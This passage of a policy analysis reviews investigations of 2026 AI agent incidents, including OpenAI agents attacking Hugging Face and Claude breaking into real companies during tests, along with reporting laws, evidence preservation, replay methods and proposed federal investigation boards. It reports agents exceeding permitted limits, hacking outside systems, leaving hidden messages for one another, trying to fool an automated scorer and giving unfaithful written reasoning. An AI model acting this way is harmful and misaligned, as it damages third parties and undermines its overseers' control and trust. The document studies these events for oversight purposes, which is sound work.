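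Neely noted that no regulator had required either report. He thought each organization was candid largely because it knew the other would publish. He compared this with the nineteenth century, when insurers paid for ship inspections and product testing long before governments required them. He expected AI rules to develop in the same way.

His point about mutual pressure is persuasive in this case, though he accepted that two reports are limited evidence. Such pressure works only if the other side knows about the incident and is willing to speak. The Australian government did not know about the Medicare breach for months, and the organizations in Anthropic's October report asked for anonymity. The Harvard workshop had also noted that insurers had done much less of this in computing.

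### "Rogue" agents and the people who ran them

Fortune called the Hugging Face attack "the rogue AI incident", and others have described such agents in similar terms. One objection is that the phrase suggests the agents escaped from careful owners, which draws attention away from the owners' decisions. Constellation Research made a version of this point about the AISI incident, where the testers had set up the conditions for an attack. Several commenters on METR's report blamed the impossible exercises in ExploitGym, and one wanted developers to stop using it. The objection may also matter in court, since California sued OpenAI in November over 80 incidents (Linford, 2026, *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court*).

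METR's timeline gives the objection considerable support. On June 26 an agent gained administrator access to the shared software store, where agents were already leaving one another messages. On July 4 they used the store so heavily that it failed, which led OpenAI to start a security investigation. OpenAI paused several tests, fixed the flaw that had given agents administrator access, replaced the store with a clean one, and approved a restart on July 7. By the next day agents had found other ways to leave messages in the new store, the main one requiring only the ordinary permission to install software.

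The important questions are who approved the restart, whether they knew about the earlier messages, and why they thought the fix was enough. METR could report the sequence of events, but the terms of its investigation excluded the safeguards and OpenAI's handling of the earlier problem. Its seven questions directly covered only one human cause, the design of ExploitGym. However, METR noted that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once and let some run for days, which gave them time to organize.

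OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes a plan to strengthen the security of the company's research systems. It also states that the guardrails OpenAI uses for its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, running the tests without equivalent guardrails was one of the causes.

Anthropic was more direct about its own part. In its July report, the company acknowledged that it and Irregular could have checked the exercises' internet connections beforehand, watched the tests live, and reviewed the records more thoroughly. It said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". But it attributed the open connection to "a misunderstanding" with Irregular and did not explain who had misunderstood what.

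Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that its engineers normally checked fictional company names against real ones but missed a little-known website in this case. It also says that the instructions gave the target's address inside the test environment, and that most runs stayed there. Anthropic, by contrast, emphasized that nothing in the instructions limited where Claude could look. Both statements may be true. To decide who should have prevented the attack, an investigator would need to see what the two companies had told each other about internet access.

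AISI gave a fairly full account of its own mistakes. Cyber Daily reported that a misconfiguration had left the exercises with no apparent solution, which AISI thought had pushed the agents towards more extreme methods. The testers also had not told the agents to avoid manipulating people, because they thought safety-trained models would not need the instruction. According to Neely, Trajectory described a gap in supervision while a manager was on medical leave. Wheeler had found this sort of ordinary detail missing from the cyber board's first two reports.

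Focusing on the test setup can also mislead. In July, Anthropic attributed the break-ins mostly to a configuration error and understated the problem with its models. In a simulated version of one of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. All three models were given the same exercise, so the exercise cannot explain the difference.

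The models' behaviour still reflects the developer's choices, because the developer trained the models. An inquiry has to cover both, and the Hugging Face inquiry shows how easily a company can have one investigated without the other. METR could read in great detail what the agents had written, but had no mandate to ask how OpenAI had trained them or who had let the tests resume.

### Speed, access and candour

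The organizations that investigated themselves were much faster than the cyber board, which took about seven months over the Exchange review.

| Incident | When it happened | When someone found it | When others learned of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | July 9–13 | By July 13 | Public, July 21 |
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | From April | July 24 | Affected organizations, from July 27; public, July 30 |
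| Anthropic's fourth break-in | January | August | Public, September 9 |
| AISI's test | July 25–28 | July 28 | Public, August 4 |
| Medicare portal | June | August | Australian government, September |
| Epoch AI's website | October | During the test | Public, November 13 |

Quick publication helped other developers. Anthropic probably would not have searched its tests in July if OpenAI had waited for a complete explanation before publishing. But the table shows that developers often took longer to detect incidents than to disclose them. Anthropic published its first report six days after finding the break-ins, the earliest of which had happened about three months earlier.

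Because the first accounts came out quickly, several needed correction. This is tolerable if the corrections are visible. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists some that followed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI added that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. Hugging Face changed its wording on how long the attack had lasted, to about four and a half days overall and two and a half inside its own systems. Dubach argues that such changes are a normal part of reporting and that the real failure would be to make them silently. Anthropic's September assessment made its correction openly, repeating the old claim and explaining why it had been wrong.

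A developer's greatest advantage in investigating an incident is its access to records and models. Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of records, restart a model from any point in an incident, and study what was happening inside the model. The cyber board had no comparable access and would have had to ask a company to do such work and trust the results. Anthropic also published the full record of the Mythos 5 incident for others to study, which goes further than the summaries and quotations in the board's reports.

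OpenAI also deserves some credit for letting outsiders in while its own investigation was still under way and for giving them more data than it had first offered. Greenblatt (2026) called this "an excellent precedent" in a summary of the METR findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

### What the inquiries could not settle

Each organization still chose what to discuss. In late September Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes, and that the problem was "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known" (quoted in Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Many of these episodes may be trivial, but the companies sorted them themselves, so outsiders cannot tell whether the published cases are the worst, the easiest to explain, or the ones that somebody else had already noticed. According to The Decoder,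 METR wanted companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own work.

None of the inquiries was set up to compare companies, but their reports point to a common factor, which is that agents were given tasks with no apparent permitted solution. ExploitGym contained many impossible exercises, AISI's exercises had no apparent solution, and Trajectory's task was impossible. Anthropic said that before these incidents it had never tested Claude on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs about whether the environment was real and had no intended solution within the exercise's limits. Agents may be much more likely to go beyond what is permitted when they cannot finish a task otherwise.

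This is only a hypothesis, because the published incidents are not a fair sample. To test it, an investigator would need to know how many agents given impossible tasks stayed within bounds, and whether some developers' models did so more often than others'. Each developer could answer for its own models, but comparing the answers would require records from several developers. The Cyber Safety Review Board made a similar comparison of cloud providers in its Exchange review. Such a comparison would be useful even if no company had behaved unusually badly.

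Outsiders can make some comparisons without permission. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* collects traces that agents have left on public websites. One entry describes models from three developers trying to get past website restrictions during benchmark runs. In another, the investigators could not identify the model or whoever was running it. Public traces can show that an incident happened, but they rarely include the agent's instructions or reasoning.

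Disputed accounts were another weakness. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and the terms of METR's investigation did not cover checking OpenAI's claims. It had to accept OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical to the incident had happened between June 26 and July 6, a period from which it saw only one agent record. It also could not explain why a large share of the agents suddenly stopped early on July 12, though it thought the cause was probably outside their control. An investigator with the power to demand OpenAI's system logs might have found the cause fairly quickly.

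Both companies brought in METR to investigate, which gave it an unusual chance to compare them. But unlike the NTSB, which doesn't need an airline's goodwill to investigate its crashes, METR had to negotiate access separately each time, and a company that disliked its first report could decline to invite it back.

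## How an investigator would learn of an AI incident and reconstruct it

### How outsiders found out in 2026

An outside investigator can't start until someone reveals an incident, and in 2026 the reporting laws did not reliably make that happen. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief that the AI policy think tank published on September 18, notes that the public learned of the incidents only from independent researchers, government testers, the AI companies and the companies their agents had broken into.

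Some companies were slow to disclose incidents. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. When OpenAI finally told the Australian government about the Medicare breach, it wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

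Fischer and Presta also set out the rules on reporting:

| Place | What developers must report | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California (Senate Bill 53) | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York (RAISE Act) and Illinois (Senate Bill 315), from the start of 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
| European Union (AI Act) | "Serious incidents" involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay |
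| United States as a whole | No federal law clearly requires reports | None in law |

California's law follows a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and state bodies check their claims. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, Singer and colleagues (2026) warn that California still has to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents.

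### Why the Hugging Face attack fell below California's threshold

Senate Bill 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or bodily injury, caused either by a developer losing control of a model or by someone stealing or tampering with its weights, the numbers that make up the model. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows that the risk of a catastrophe is materially higher.

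Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the known damage was far below a billion dollars. The fourth kind comes closest, since the agents were trying to fool the scorer they believed was watching them, during a test of hacking, not deception. But someone would still have to show that the episode made a catastrophe on that scale materially more likely. According to GovAI, California officials said the attack did not meet the threshold. That is a reasonable reading of the law, but it means that hundreds of agents can break into another company without triggering a duty to tell the state.

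The EU's reporting requirement is less clear. OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient, but Fischer and Presta doubt that OpenAI had to report it at all. The AI Act's definition of a reportable incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The European Commission has said in non-binding guidance that the definition also includes cybersecurity breaches. Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office has opened an investigation, but Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission was still planning formal investigations.

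### The White House's demand

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that form failed to load, it found the real one. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force then said AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. A few days later the Force asked Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

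No clear federal law supports the word "must" in this demand. Companies that want government contracts or goodwill will probably comply, but what would happen to one that didn't is less clear.

A deadline also doesn't help when the developer hasn't noticed the incident. Claude sent its false murder tip to the Philadelphia police in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard in early October. A 15-day limit counted from discovery would have made little or no difference. The state laws require companies to report to state authorities, so a company that met its deadline might still leave the victim uninformed.

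### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI wants governments to:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. cover incidents during training, evaluation and a developer's internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it;
5. specify what data developers must preserve;
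6. try out "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly;
7. make developers plan their repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The second recommendation is the easiest to defend. Most of the known incidents of 2026 happened in tests, but this did not help the people whose computers the agents entered.

Near misses are harder because people don't agree on what one is. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not. Three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, define it differently in their voluntary *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, issued on October 16, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI. The agencies say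 a "control incident" happens when an agent breaches its operator's limits in some significant way without instructions to do so, even if this affects nobody outside the company. They define a near miss as an event that falls short of a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

If an agent escapes from its test environment and looks around the internet but does no damage, Wei and Heim would call it a near miss, while the agencies would call it an incident. The agencies' definition seems better for AI agents, because an investigator can usually tell from the records whether an agent crossed a limit, but often has to guess how much harm might have followed.

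Hoefer makes the usual argument for collecting near misses, that they can reveal which failures keep almost happening, whereas an accident reveals only one failure. The reports could also show which alarming behaviours rarely lead to harm. The main objection is that there would be too many reports. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly examining tens of thousands of episodes by September 2026, and a blocked attempt to reach a website might count as a near miss many times a day. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to set their own severity scores, but list such scores as an area for future work. Until there is a common scale, it might be sensible to ask for a line or two of standard data on most near misses and a full report on very few.

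### Openly released models and other people's reports

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run them. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reporting laws aimed at the largest developers will miss incidents that happen after a model is downloaded. The developer of a downloaded model can't see how people use it, and so has nothing to report. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models, running locally, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

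New York's law covers models based on the computing power and money spent on training them. Matias and Zhang would instead base coverage on how much an agent can do on its own, where it works and what tools it has, and would collect reports from everyone in the chain from developer to user. They are right that the information is spread along that chain, but a reporting duty on millions of users would be difficult to enforce, and mostly the conscientious ones would comply. It would be more realistic to start with the businesses that host models and sell agents.

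Other industries provide good evidence that extra reporters are useful. In one example from Wei and Heim's review of nine safety-critical industries, US aviation authorities receive reports of an estimated 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most come through one central system, but air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that someone else had filed. An AI incident may similarly leave different traces with the developer, the testing firm, the customer and the owner of the website. The federal practices advise companies to set up a channel for reports from outsiders, which would at least give the next Australian official or website owner somewhere to send a report.

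Wei and Heim also found that reporting systems are rarely effective both for learning from incidents and for holding companies responsible. A company will not volunteer its mistakes to an agency that fines it for them, which is the problem GovAI's safe harbor is meant to solve. Hoefer observes that a candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is also what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants. Aviation solves this by running separate systems. An AI regime could do the same, with a confidential channel for near misses and mandatory reporting of serious incidents, backed by penalties for companies that don't report.

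### The evidence, and what goes missing without it

An investigator who learns of an incident still needs evidence to reconstruct it. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the three state laws require reports but do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence a developer must keep. The federal practices are voluntary but go further. By Hoefer's account, they call for companies to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse root causes and write after-action reports.

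An investigator would start with the agent record. If the company didn't save it, the investigator has only the traces the agent left on other people's systems, which show what it did but seldom why. It is easy to neglect the part of the record that shows what the agent received back. NIST, NSA and CISA do not treat an action as uninstructed if a hostile outsider prompted it, for example by planting text on a web page for the agent to read. Without a copy of that page, an investigator may be unable to tell a hijacked agent from one that chose to attack. The log also has to be somewhere the agent can't reach. At Hugging Face, agents at one point gained administrator access to the software store they used for messages.

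The investigator next needs the exact version of the model and its settings. Companies often update and retire models, and a later version may behave differently. If the old version is gone, nobody can run the same agent again. Wijk and colleagues ran into this problem at OpenAI, which had encrypted the main model. An encrypted model can still serve as evidence if someone keeps the key and an investigator can get permission to use it.

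The instructions and tools show what the operator asked for. They include the task, any standing rules, and the software that connects the model to a browser or command line. Anthropic and its contractor Irregular stressed different parts of the instructions when they explained Claude's break-ins, and an outsider without the full text could not judge between the two explanations. If the instructions are lost, an investigator may be unable to tell whether an agent disobeyed its limits or was never given any.

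Permissions are different from instructions, because an agent may be able to do things that nobody meant to allow. An investigator needs a list of the passwords, accounts and network connections the agent could use at the time. This evidence disappears quickly, since a responsible engineer will fix the security flaw first. Without a copy of the settings from before the repair, it is hard to know whether the agent got around a restriction or there was no restriction in place. The federal agencies' recommendation to run agents on single-use computers could make this worse. It limits what an agent can leave behind for others, but it also deletes the evidence unless the company copies it first.

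An investigator would next need the monitoring alerts, along with a record of who saw each one and what they did about it. The alerts alone don't show whether nobody read a warning or somebody read it and dismissed it. If the company doesn't keep the monitor's settings, nobody can work out why it didn't raise an alert.

The training history might explain where the behaviour came from. It covers what the developer rewarded and penalized, and whether similar conduct had appeared earlier. Without it, investigators will tend to blame the test in which the trouble surfaced. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The paper's guidelines include a section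 on investigating misalignment incidents. Such documents would help an investigator because they would record what the developer believed before anything went wrong. The investigator might still not find the cause, as happened when Anthropic looked for the source of Claude's biased reasoning.

The last kind of evidence is the staff's messages and records of decisions, which can show who knew about an earlier warning, how they interpreted it and who approved continuing. Many companies delete chat messages automatically. Once the messages are gone, the investigator has to rely on people's memories, which may have shifted in their own favor over time.

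A year looks like a sensible minimum for keeping the records of agents that can reach the internet, even though those records are enormous. In the 2026 cases, Anthropic took about seven months to find Claude's fourth break-in. Companies in the Exchange case commonly kept logs for 30 days, and the Cyber Safety Review Board recommended six months for cloud customers' logs. Under either policy, the logs of that break-in would have been gone before Anthropic found it.

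### Running the agent again

According to NIST, NSA and CISA, the target of an ordinary cyber incident is a computer system or its information. In a control incident the AI system is the source, so investigators can more or less repeat the incident with the same agent under slightly different conditions. The board never had that opportunity. CISA could copy most of the Exchange hackers' method on a test account, but it could not ask the hackers to break in again.

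The investigator restores the record to a point just before the important decision and lets the model continue from there many times. The investigator then changes one thing, such as a sentence in the instructions, repeats the runs, and compares how often the model makes the same choice. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both used versions of this method in 2026.

An investigator needs many reruns because a model usually picks each word partly at random, and one different choice early on can lead to very different behaviour. If a model attacks in 30% of runs, a single rerun has a 70% chance of showing no attack, while ten reruns have only about a 3% chance of all showing none. Rarer behaviour takes many more runs to find. An investigator needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 1,000. Behaviour that rare still matters, because a company that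 launches 30,000 agents should expect about 30 of them to show it.

The outside world is harder to restore than the model. Websites change, and investigators can't let an agent attack the real victim again, so they have to replay the incident against a copy. The agents that targeted Epoch AI's website twice recognized a copy and went back to the original. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, or it may behave worse if it concludes that its actions have no real effects. Investigators can check whether the model behaves differently when it writes that it suspects a test, but it may also have suspicions it doesn't write down.

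The most awkward difference from earlier kinds of evidence is that an agent's written reasoning appears to explain its actions but may not give the real reason for them. Anthropic had to withdraw claims about Claude's beliefs that were based on what Claude had written. Matias and Zhang argue that models trained by reinforcement learning have an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimize the problem.

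Replay partly solves this problem because it can test an agent's stated reason without assuming that the agent was honest. If an agent writes that it attacked to get a password, the investigator can give it the password at the start and see whether it still attacks. If it does, its explanation was at best incomplete. This test can rule out false reasons, though it won't reveal the true one. Investigators of human hackers can't rerun an attack in this way.

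### The Hugging Face case, reviewed twice

Suppose a body like the Cyber Safety Review Board had reviewed the Hugging Face attack, relying on voluntary answers, and OpenAI had cooperated as fully as Microsoft did in 2023. The board would have interviewed engineers, sent written questions and asked other developers how they contain their agents. Hugging Face, as the victim, would have had good reason to hand over its logs.

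We can imagine a second review in which OpenAI had to preserve all seven kinds of evidence, starting at the first sign of trouble on June 26. The model would stay in a secure facility, where investigators could run it but not copy it.

| Question | Voluntary answers | Preserved records and model access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What did the agents do, and in what order? | Mostly settled | Settled |
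| Did anything important happen between June 26 and July 6? | OpenAI's word only | Settled, if the logs are complete |
| Why did many agents stop suddenly on July 12? | Settled only if OpenAI looked for the cause and shared it | Probably settled |
| Why did the agents attack? | A likely explanation | An explanation that investigators have tested |
| Who approved the restart on July 7, and what did they know? | What staff remember and choose to say | Mostly settled, from messages |
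| How did training produce the behaviour? | Not settled | Partly settled at best |
| Would the agents have done something worse elsewhere? | Not settled | Some evidence, but no firm answer |
| Would other developers' agents have done the same? | Settled only if the others agreed to run the test | Settled only if investigators could use the others' models too |

The first column is partly grounded in a real case, because METR's investigation was voluntary and had narrower terms. Wijk and colleagues answered the first question very well and the fourth convincingly. OpenAI's own account was weaker on the human side. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) wrote that OpenAI's technical report contained some good practical steps but a "distinct lack of self-reflection" about decision making and safety culture. A board with experienced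 interviewers might have drawn out more, as the Cyber Safety Review Board did from Microsoft about the blog post.

The second review would gain most on the question of why the agents attacked. METR's explanation is that impossible exercises and fear of an automated scorer led to the attack. Investigators could test this by running the agents in four conditions. Half the agents would get solvable exercises and half would get impossible ones. Within each half, some would be told at the outset that nothing checks their method, and the rest would not. If METR is right, attacks should be common among agents that get impossible exercises and aren't told this, and much rarer in the other three conditions. If the agents attacked just as often with solvable exercises, that would cast doubt on the popular explanation that impossible tasks drove them to it.

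But telling an agent about the scoring may itself make it suspect a test. About 700 agents also carried out the attack together, sharing tips, so running one agent alone might miss what made it happen. Rebuilding the whole group would be extremely expensive. It would be cheaper to restore the message board's contents and restart single agents from the moment they first read about the plan there.

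The other large gain would be in understanding the restart, which depends on what OpenAI's staff wrote to one another between July 4 and July 7, not on access to the models. If an engineer wrote that the agents would probably find another way to communicate, a reader would see everything that followed differently. If nobody raised the possibility, the lesson would be about something else, perhaps who took part in the discussion.

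An investigator could use legal compulsion to obtain the documents, but secure access to the model needs separate arrangements. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers to access models and the issue of mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in the country's rules. The AI Security Institute has the expertise to run such a replay but, like METR, cannot compel a company that refuses access.

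### What to publish

NIST, NSA and CISA treat notifying affected parties, reporting to the government and disclosing to the public as separate practices. This division is useful because the three audiences need different amounts of detail, and most disputes over secrecy concern only public disclosure.

Trade secrets are the most common reason for cutting material from a report and probably the easiest to handle. Readers of a report on the Hugging Face attack need to know that the agents feared an automated scorer, but they don't need OpenAI's scoring code. Problems arise when the company decides what to cut, as OpenAI could with METR's report. The training details it removed may well be commercially sensitive, but they are also what many readers would most like to know. It would be better for the investigators to decide, after hearing the company's objections, and to state what kind of material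 they left out and whether it affected their conclusions. METR did the last part even under OpenAI's terms.

Investigators should delay publishing dangerous details more often than they withhold them entirely. A report shouldn't describe a vulnerability in someone's network before they have fixed it, but a few weeks or months later there is usually little left to protect. It is harder to decide whether to publish the methods agents use to evade monitoring, because other developers need to know about them to check their own systems, but future models may train on whatever is public. It is hard to say how much a model would learn from one more report. Anthropic evidently judged the risk acceptable when it published the full record of an attack by Mythos 5. A cautious board could send the technical details to other developers first, then publish a less technical account.

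Classified material could become a larger problem for AI investigations than it was for the cyber board. A defence official is designing the federal reporting process, and the NSA helped write the incident practices, so some of the evidence may end up in secret systems even if it began as an ordinary company log. Readers can't check a finding that rests on secret evidence. At the Senate hearing in January 2024, Tarah Wheeler argued against giving the board any classified material, partly because it requires security clearances. Senator Richard Blumenthal doubted that her approach would work.

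Both had a point. The board's first three reviews used little classified information, which supports Wheeler. But the board did use classified data to check whether anyone had exploited the Log4j flaw before it became public, and it had no other comparable source for what foreign hackers were doing. Investigators wouldn't need classified information for most agent incidents, since the evidence is in the developer's own records and no foreign government is involved. They might need it if they suspected that a hostile state had planted the instructions an agent followed. A few people with clearances could then examine the intelligence and report whether it contradicted the public account, which is roughly what US intelligence agencies did for the Log4j review.

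## Proposals for a standing board, September to December 2026

By September 2026, people outside Congress were asking for a permanent federal investigator of AI incidents. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026), published on September 8, reports that experts wanted a new agency to do this. It quotes the argument that harm had been limited so far, but "luck is no substitute for the law".

Two bills in Congress would set up something like a standing board. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced one on September 24. Representatives Luttrell and Torres introduced the other, the ROOT CAUSE Act, in November.

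### Senator Markey's bill

Markey proposes a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The President would appoint its five members to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three could come from one party (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). The NTSB has the same number of members, term length and party limit, so Markey probably used it as his model.

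The bill would fix several of the old board's weaknesses, as a comparison with Johnson's description shows:

| Feature | Cyber Safety Review Board | Markey's bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | The President, the Secretary or CISA's director chose the cases | Attacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure; also near misses |
| Independence | Inside Homeland Security, with part-time members | Five members confirmed by the Senate, who coordinate with the Secretary of Commerce |
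| Compulsion | None | Subpoenas for witnesses |
| Staff | A handful of CISA employees | Engineers, malware analysts and digital forensics experts |
| Conflicts of interest | Recusal, which ethics lawyers decided | No rule mentioned |
| AI evidence | No AI agent cases | Forensics staff, but no mention of records that developers must keep |
| Publication | No duty, though the board published all three reviews | No deadline mentioned |
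| Follow-up | No duty on anyone to respond | None mentioned |

The new board would also study weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in federal oversight. Like the CSRB, it would run no-fault reviews, and it would work separately from regulators.

Markey argued that the public was learning important details "piecemeal" and that companies had little incentive to disclose their failures. The events of 2026 mostly support him. It took METR to work out why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI limited what METR could study. Anthropic is a partial exception, since it published an unflattering correction of its own July report.

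The link to the Commerce Department could create a conflict of interest. Commerce includes NIST, which tests advanced AI models. If NIST had tested a model that later broke into someone's computers, the board might have to ask whether the tests should have caught the problem. The NTSB sits outside the Department of Transportation to avoid this kind of conflict. Johnson's description does not make clear how much control the Secretary would have, and a duty to exchange information would be much less worrying than a right to approve cases.

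The subpoena power may also be too narrow. Engineers' testimony is useful, but investigators of an AI agent incident also need the agent's records and a way to rerun the model. A law should cover both explicitly, because a company could otherwise spend months in court arguing that a subpoena does not oblige it to let outsiders use its model.

### The ROOT CAUSE Act

The ROOT CAUSE Act would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. DiMolfetta (2026) covered the bill in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* on November 18, during a run of technology outages. Lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for the federal government's own AI agents and closer coordination between CISA and technology companies.

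The two bills differ in what their boards would investigate as well as where they would sit. Markey's board would concentrate on AI agents, while Luttrell and Torres's would also cover cyber incidents, which could make it a fuller replacement for the CSRB. The wider remit would help because investigators often won't know at first whether an AI agent, a person or a software bug caused an incident. It would also give the staff work in a year with few serious AI incidents.

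A board inside CISA could start work sooner than a new agency, because CISA already has technical staff, access to intelligence and contacts across the industry. The board would probably cost less as well.

The old board's tie to CISA made some phone companies wary of the agency during the Salt Typhoon review. An AI developer that needed CISA's help to stop its agents would have the same reason to hesitate before asking. In November 2026 Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir, to lead the agency. If CISA's director had any say over the board's cases or members, Palantir's competitors might also want assurances about that influence.

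A law could separate the board from the rest of CISA by giving it its own budget and staff and barring it from using what companies told CISA in confidence. Companies might not trust such a barrier, since similar assurances did not persuade all the phone companies in 2024.

### Would the bills have covered Hugging Face?

Johnson describes Markey's bill as a response to AI models that escape test environments and reach live systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July. But the attack on Hugging Face may not meet the bill's trigger. Hugging Face is a private company, so its computers are not federal systems. Federal law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The government counts information technology among its critical sectors, but it would be hard to argue that every company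 in the sector is that vital.

The board's authority to study the AI supply chain is a better basis for taking the case. Many businesses use models and data downloaded from Hugging Face, so a break-in there could have spread to them. That would probably be enough for the board to investigate, though a company unwilling to answer a subpoena might dispute it.

The same test gives odd results for the other incidents of 2026:

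| Incident | Within Markey's trigger? |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Doubtful as an attack; probably as a supply-chain weakness |
| Claude's visa applications on a State Department website | Yes, if filling in a form counts as an attack |
| Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police | Arguable, since police are an emergency service but not federal |
| Malicious code that Claude submitted to a software project in the British test | Possibly, as a supply-chain weakness |
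| OpenAI's agent in the Australian Medicare portal | Probably not, since the victim was a foreign government |
| Agents that targeted Epoch AI's website | No |

The trigger is flawed because it depends mainly on who owned the computers. An agent that escapes onto the internet may reach a federal website or a small charity more or less by chance, and the developer's failure would be the same in either case. A trigger based on what the agent did would make more sense. The federal agencies' definition of a "control incident" is already based on that, and the Hugging Face attack easily meets it. The board would also need a severity threshold and the freedom to decline cases, or it would have far too many.

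Which incidents the ROOT CAUSE Act would cover depends largely on the threshold Congress chooses. If Congress kept the CSRB's test of a "significant cyber incident", the Hugging Face attack would arguably qualify, because that test includes harm to public confidence and does not depend on who the victim is. The November outages could also qualify.

Any trigger also depends on the board hearing about the incident, and Johnson's description of Markey's bill mentions no duty on companies to report. Without that duty, the board would often learn of an incident only when it became public.

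### Would the members have survived 2025?

The January 2025 memo applied to Homeland Security's advisory committees, so it would not have covered Markey's board. The President might still have been able to remove the board's members. Johnson mentions no limit on the President's power to do so, and the NTSB's vice chair lost his seat even though the NTSB has such a limit.

The party limit would offer only limited protection, because it restricts whom the President can add to the board but does not require him to fill vacant seats. Suppose a board had three Republicans and two Democrats, and needed three members for a quorum, as the NTSB does. A Republican president could remove both Democrats and still have a working board, but companies and the public would have less reason to think it impartial.

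The ROOT CAUSE Act would leave its board more exposed by placing it in Homeland Security, like the old one. The department could not abolish a board that Congress had created, but the 2025 memo removed all the members of 20 such committees. The members might be safer from removal if the law made them officers with fixed terms rather than advisers. CISA's workforce cuts could still affect the board's staff.

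A less visible risk is that nobody gets appointed. A president who disliked Markey's board could leave it empty by making no nominations, without having to dismiss anyone. CISA itself had no permanent director for nearly two years after January 2025. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents and, like Markey's board, has five Senate-confirmed seats, had only one member for more than a year from 2020.

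Congress could reduce this risk by letting career staff open cases, issue preservation orders and publish factual findings when the board lacks a quorum. The members would still have to approve conclusions and recommendations. Some senators might object to giving that much power to officials they had not confirmed, but otherwise all work stops when the board is empty, as happened with Salt Typhoon.

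### Bills that would do something else

Several other bills from 2026 deal with dangerous AI systems, and it is easy to confuse them with the proposals for an investigation board.

| Bill | What it would set up | When it would mainly apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent audits and transparency reports for large AI developers | Regularly, whether or not anything had gone wrong |
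| AI Kill Switch Act | Incident reports to Homeland Security, and government power to order a shutdown | During an emergency |
| Senator Warner's bill | An AI Risk Board inside NIST, linked to testing | Before developers release a model |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, with four cosponsors. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as part of an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. The LessWrong forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the sponsors took seven weeks to turn the 269-page draft into a bill, which is fast for Congress. Under the draft, the government would license outside organizations to check whether developers comply. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the draft would also have the Government Accountability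 Office audit the security of AI models' weights.

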